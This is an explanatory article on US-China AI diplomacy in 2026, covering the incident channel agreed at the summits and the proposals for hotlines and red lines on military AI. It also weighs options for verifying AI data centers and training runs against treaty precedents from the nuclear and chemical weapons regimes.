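Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping made the main agreement in Washington in September 2026. They set up a U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to open a communication channel for incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. China's statement mentioned the dialogue, the channel and a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two countries' militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

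The channel is a confidence-building measure, like the notices that European armies exchange under the Vienna Document. Those notices normally arrive at least 42 days before an exercise, but an incident message arrives only after something has gone wrong. Neither government has promised to use the channel to announce a training run.

Officials have not explained which incidents would count or what each side would report (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In interviews for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected a warning if an AI agent broke into computers in the other country, and Kyle Chan of Brookings gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

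Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents. A bill introduced in July would give American developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* by Fist, Khan and colleagues. If a company used all of that time, the US government might have nothing to tell China for three days.

### Red lines and a hotline

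Shortly before the September summit, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published proposals to the US and Chinese governments for red lines, human control and a hotline. They did not propose an inspectorate like the IAEA's, though The Straits Times' headline, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, may suggest one. Both take part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have convened since 2019.

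Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang also wants both countries to adopt one definition of "meaningful human control", so that they can't use the same words for very different amounts of machine autonomy. Observers at a drone exercise could measure that an operator spends 20 seconds on each target, but they would need an agreed definition to judge whether that operator was in control.

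Jiang's hotline would let one government tell the other that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. The main doubt is whether anyone would answer. Chinese officials refused American calls in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has written that Chinese officials won't talk until their leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. The crises that Sisson and Jiang describe could leave only minutes to respond. A hotline would therefore help most if duty officers could send a few prepared messages, such as "we did not order this", without seeking approval.

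### Different accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. The next day Trump told reporters that they were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". The administration did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific agreement about military AI. His words, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, leave some doubt about what it covers. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". In a third version, he said that no major operation should start without a human. A swarm of 40 drones that picked its own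 targets in a border skirmish would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. It might also satisfy the third if an officer launched the swarm and then left it alone.

China's account was more general. Xi called for closer communication to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, the state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese readout also promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Neither government put Bessent's agreement in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The two accounts are compatible, but a verifier would have no agreed text to check conduct against.

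Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). They could do this without showing each other their models.

Russian President Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi for a meeting in Shenzhen. The three promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the leaders' declaration.

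### The UN decision on autonomous weapons

On 21 November, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. They did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding, and the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

The decision provides for drafting but doesn't include visits, observers or inspection. Negotiators could still add some of these. But the conference's parent treaty, a 1980 convention on particularly harmful conventional weapons, has no inspectors, so any system for checking autonomous weapons would have to be built from scratch.

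### What Washington and Beijing would accept

In September Bessent called for "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers, according to Sedensky (2026) in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. Days later Trump told reporters that the United States was at least a year ahead and said, "I'm not looking to open it up." The two statements are compatible if the transparency covers accidents but not progress, but they still make foreign observers at an American training run unlikely. Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

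Trump's reasoning fits Daley's account of a leader who expects to stay ahead and so sees no benefit in showing a rival anything. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If it does catch up, Trump's successors may find mutual visits more attractive than he does.

China is more willing to discuss AI as an arms-control subject. Its foreign ministry has assigned AI to the department that handles nuclear weapons and missiles, while responsibility in Washington is spread across several agencies. In June China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting that military AI could lead to miscalculation and escalation. After the September summit, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" and asked for the UN to have a central role in governing AI, according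 to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

None of these Chinese statements mentions foreign inspectors. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative stresses respect for national sovereignty, and Chinese officials also argue that AI safety must not become an excuse for technological barriers. They had new reason to suspect such an excuse in November, when the United States tightened its limits on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

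China's record in other fields shows how it might negotiate. It has accepted hundreds of routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it does not reject foreign inspectors in principle. But in the nuclear test-ban talks of the 1990s, it objected to letting other countries' intelligence trigger an inspection and wanted approval to require a large number of votes. Negotiators settled on 30 of the 51 votes in the governing council. Under the chemical convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless there is a vote to stop it.

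The US and China also disagree about who should run an AI inspectorate. A UN body would fit China's stated position but not Trump's. An inspectorate run by the two governments alone would suit Trump but exclude most of the countries China says it wants to include.

### Four proposals

| Proposal | What governments would do | Foreign access to data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings | Hold regular meetings of technical experts | None |
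| Fist and colleagues | Prepare in the United States, partly by speeding up work on verification technology | None for now |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Create an international inspectorate | Continuous monitoring and some visits |
| Scher and colleagues | Ban the largest training runs and some research | Monitoring of how AI chips are used |

In their Brookings proposal, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander want the US-China dialogue to avoid bargaining. Experts would compare ways to test whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, and ways to prevent it. Each country would then act for its own reasons. MacCarthy and Schonander want to follow the example of the 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, because neither leader made that promise conditional on the other's. They think the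 two sides need to rebuild some trust before they discuss red lines, and that demands over chip exports or open-source models would ruin the talks.

This is the easiest proposal to carry out, and the September dialogue already resembles it. But each government would promise only what it was willing to do anyway, and neither would learn whether the other had told the truth. MacCarthy and Schonander would also keep Chinese access to American models off the agenda. That is realistic, since Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request to use its Mythos model, but it rules out testing that could let a rival learn what a new model can do.

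In work for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, Fist and colleagues start from a different worry, that governments may one day need to slow AI research and have no way to do it. They aren't certain that slowing down would do more good than harm, so they looked for measures that would have few downsides if the danger never came. Better verification technology qualifies because it would make agreements possible between countries that don't trust each other, without committing them to sign any.

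Verification tools may not change any leader's mind. nacicankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 researchers and representatives of companies and nonprofits discussed this problem. Some argued that verification would remove the most common excuse for racing. Others replied that governments currently think the rewards of AI outweigh its risks, and that working tools would not change this by themselves. Fist and colleagues also recommend extending the American lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. A Chinese official who read both recommendations could reasonably wonder whether the tools were meant to make an agreement fair or to help enforce that lead.

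Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose creating a new organization rather than giving the job to the IAEA. It would continuously collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would routinely visit the most important sites, and would visit other sites when the data looked odd or a member state asked. Some anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, because states have been reluctant to accuse a country that has a powerful ally.

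Automatic triggers would solve that problem but cause many unnecessary inspections. The 1,000 monitored sites in the earlier example would produce 365 false alarms a year. If every alarm led to a visit that took 30 person-days, inspectors would spend almost 11,000 person-days a year on innocent sites. That would occupy about 55 inspectors, more than half as many as the OPCW has. A second remote check before each visit would greatly reduce the number of visits. China would probably still object, since it opposed much weaker triggers in the test-ban talks.

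Governments could easily afford to pay inspectors as much as some leading AI engineers earn, since one large data center costs billions. Covering about 500 data centers would take 300 inspectors. At the $130,000 that senior IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn, their salaries would total up to $39 million a year. At $500,000, the bottom of the range that Andersson Sundén and colleagues give for leading AI engineers, the total would be $150 million. Governments would find it harder to explain to the organization's other staff why AI inspectors earned about four times as much as they did.

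The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI goes furthest. They believe nobody knows how to make AI safe once it is much smarter than humans, and that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. A pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, so they want the two countries to lead a worldwide halt together. An executive council, made up at first of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. The parties would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and restrict research that brings superhuman AI closer. They would use interviews and whistleblowers to check the research limits.

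Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up useful technology and America's lead, could leak secrets, and lacks political support. Its low threshold would also make this treaty depend more than any other on finding every chip, because a thousand H100s, few enough for satellites to miss, could perform 10^24 operations in about 29 days. They accept this and would have intelligence agencies and police search for existing chips, but governments would have to complete most of that search before they could trust the halt.

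### Steps in order of intrusiveness

These proposals need not compete, because governments could take the less intrusive steps while they argue about the others.

| Step | Who would have to consent | What would show that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Notices and briefings | Both governments, and the companies that supply the facts | Each side announces large new sites before the other finds them, and duty officers answer surprise test calls |
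| Reciprocal visits | Also the site's owner and tenants, or the armed forces for an exercise | Visitors choose some of what they see, and the host invites them back after an unfavorable report |
| Joint trials of instruments | Both governments' security and export-control agencies, and the laboratories taking part | Scientists from both countries agree on the instruments' error rates |
| Standing inspection | Also legislatures, and the countries that make the chips | Inspectors find errors planted to test them, and settle most alarms without a public accusation |

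Governments could start exchanging notices with almost no new arrangements, because they could send them through the September channel. They might begin with new data centers above 100 megawatts, which a rival can check by satellite, and add training runs later. If China announced three new sites in a year and American satellites found five, the United States would have reason to doubt Chinese notices before it had to rely on one it couldn't check.

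The United States and China have a voluntary 2014 memorandum on military activities. Under it, either could invite two officers from the other country to a drone trial without negotiating a new agreement. It would be more useful for the officers to see how the drones behave after losing their radio link than to attend a parade.

Data center visits would be harder to make fair. If each side made one visit, Chinese engineers in an American company's newest hall would probably learn more than American engineers would at Horinger. The two sides could reduce the imbalance by choosing halls that have older chips and run only inference. They would learn little about the next large training run from such visits, but they would find out whether their rules on cameras, routes and covered racks worked.

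### Trials before a treaty

A nuclear precedent shows how scientists could test instruments before their governments agree on what to limit. In 1976, thirteen years after the dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections, a disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts at Sweden's suggestion, with members from both Cold War blocs and neutral countries. Governments asked the group how countries could collect and share records of earth tremors, but not whether the results would be good enough to police a test ban. The scientists could therefore keep working while their governments disagreed about how much uncertainty to accept.

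The group organized three international trials. In the 1984 trial, several dozen countries exchanged readings, largely through a network that weather services used. The second trial was in 1991. During the third, which began in 1995, stations sent data to an experimental center near Washington while diplomats in Geneva were still negotiating the test-ban treaty. The diplomats finished in 1996, less than three years after they started, partly because the scientists had already worked out much of the monitoring system.

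American and Soviet scientists held a more intrusive trial in 1988, when each team measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. Two years later their governments agreed on checks for a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests, and the treaty came into force.

For AI, scientists could begin with a small cluster in a neutral country. Nvidia's H200 would be a convenient chip because Kimpson has already measured its power use. It is also the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under American licenses, so neither side would reveal hardware that the other couldn't get. Chinese scientists could bring Huawei chips as well, to test whether the same probe works on both.

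One team would run a secret mixture of training and permitted work while the other watched the instruments, and then they would swap. If the teams caught all of 300 hidden training jobs, they could be 95 percent confident that the instruments missed no more than about 1 percent of such jobs. To show with the same confidence that false alarms occurred in no more than 0.1 percent of tests, they would need about 3,000 periods of permitted work without an alarm. At five minutes each, this would take a little over ten days. The jobs would have to vary widely, because repeating the same task 3,000 times would be weak evidence of how the instruments handle other tasks.

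The teams would also have to try to fool each other's instruments. The seismologists had an easier start, because they could practice every day on earthquakes, which involve no deliberate concealment.

Joint trials are listed below visits in the table, but a trial like this could come first because it would reveal less than a visit to a working data center. Finding Chinese partners may be the harder task. Participants at the Berkeley workshop were planning small demonstrations of network taps, but according to nacicankaya they found essentially no community in mainland China working on AI verification for treaties. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue could help recruit partners there. Chinese officials will have good reason to distrust instruments designed only by Americans and Europeans.

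### What standing inspection would require

A treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, and inspectors would need a legal way into private buildings. Under the 1998 US law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, the government can ask a judge for a warrant if an owner refuses entry. But the law also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention gives host countries no such right. If the US made the same exception for AI, China could copy it, and each country could then close the sites that worried the other most.

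The nuclear test ban treaty can't take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and neither the United States nor China has done so. Until then, no one can demand an on-site inspection under it. But most of its planned 337 monitoring facilities are working, and the network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests.
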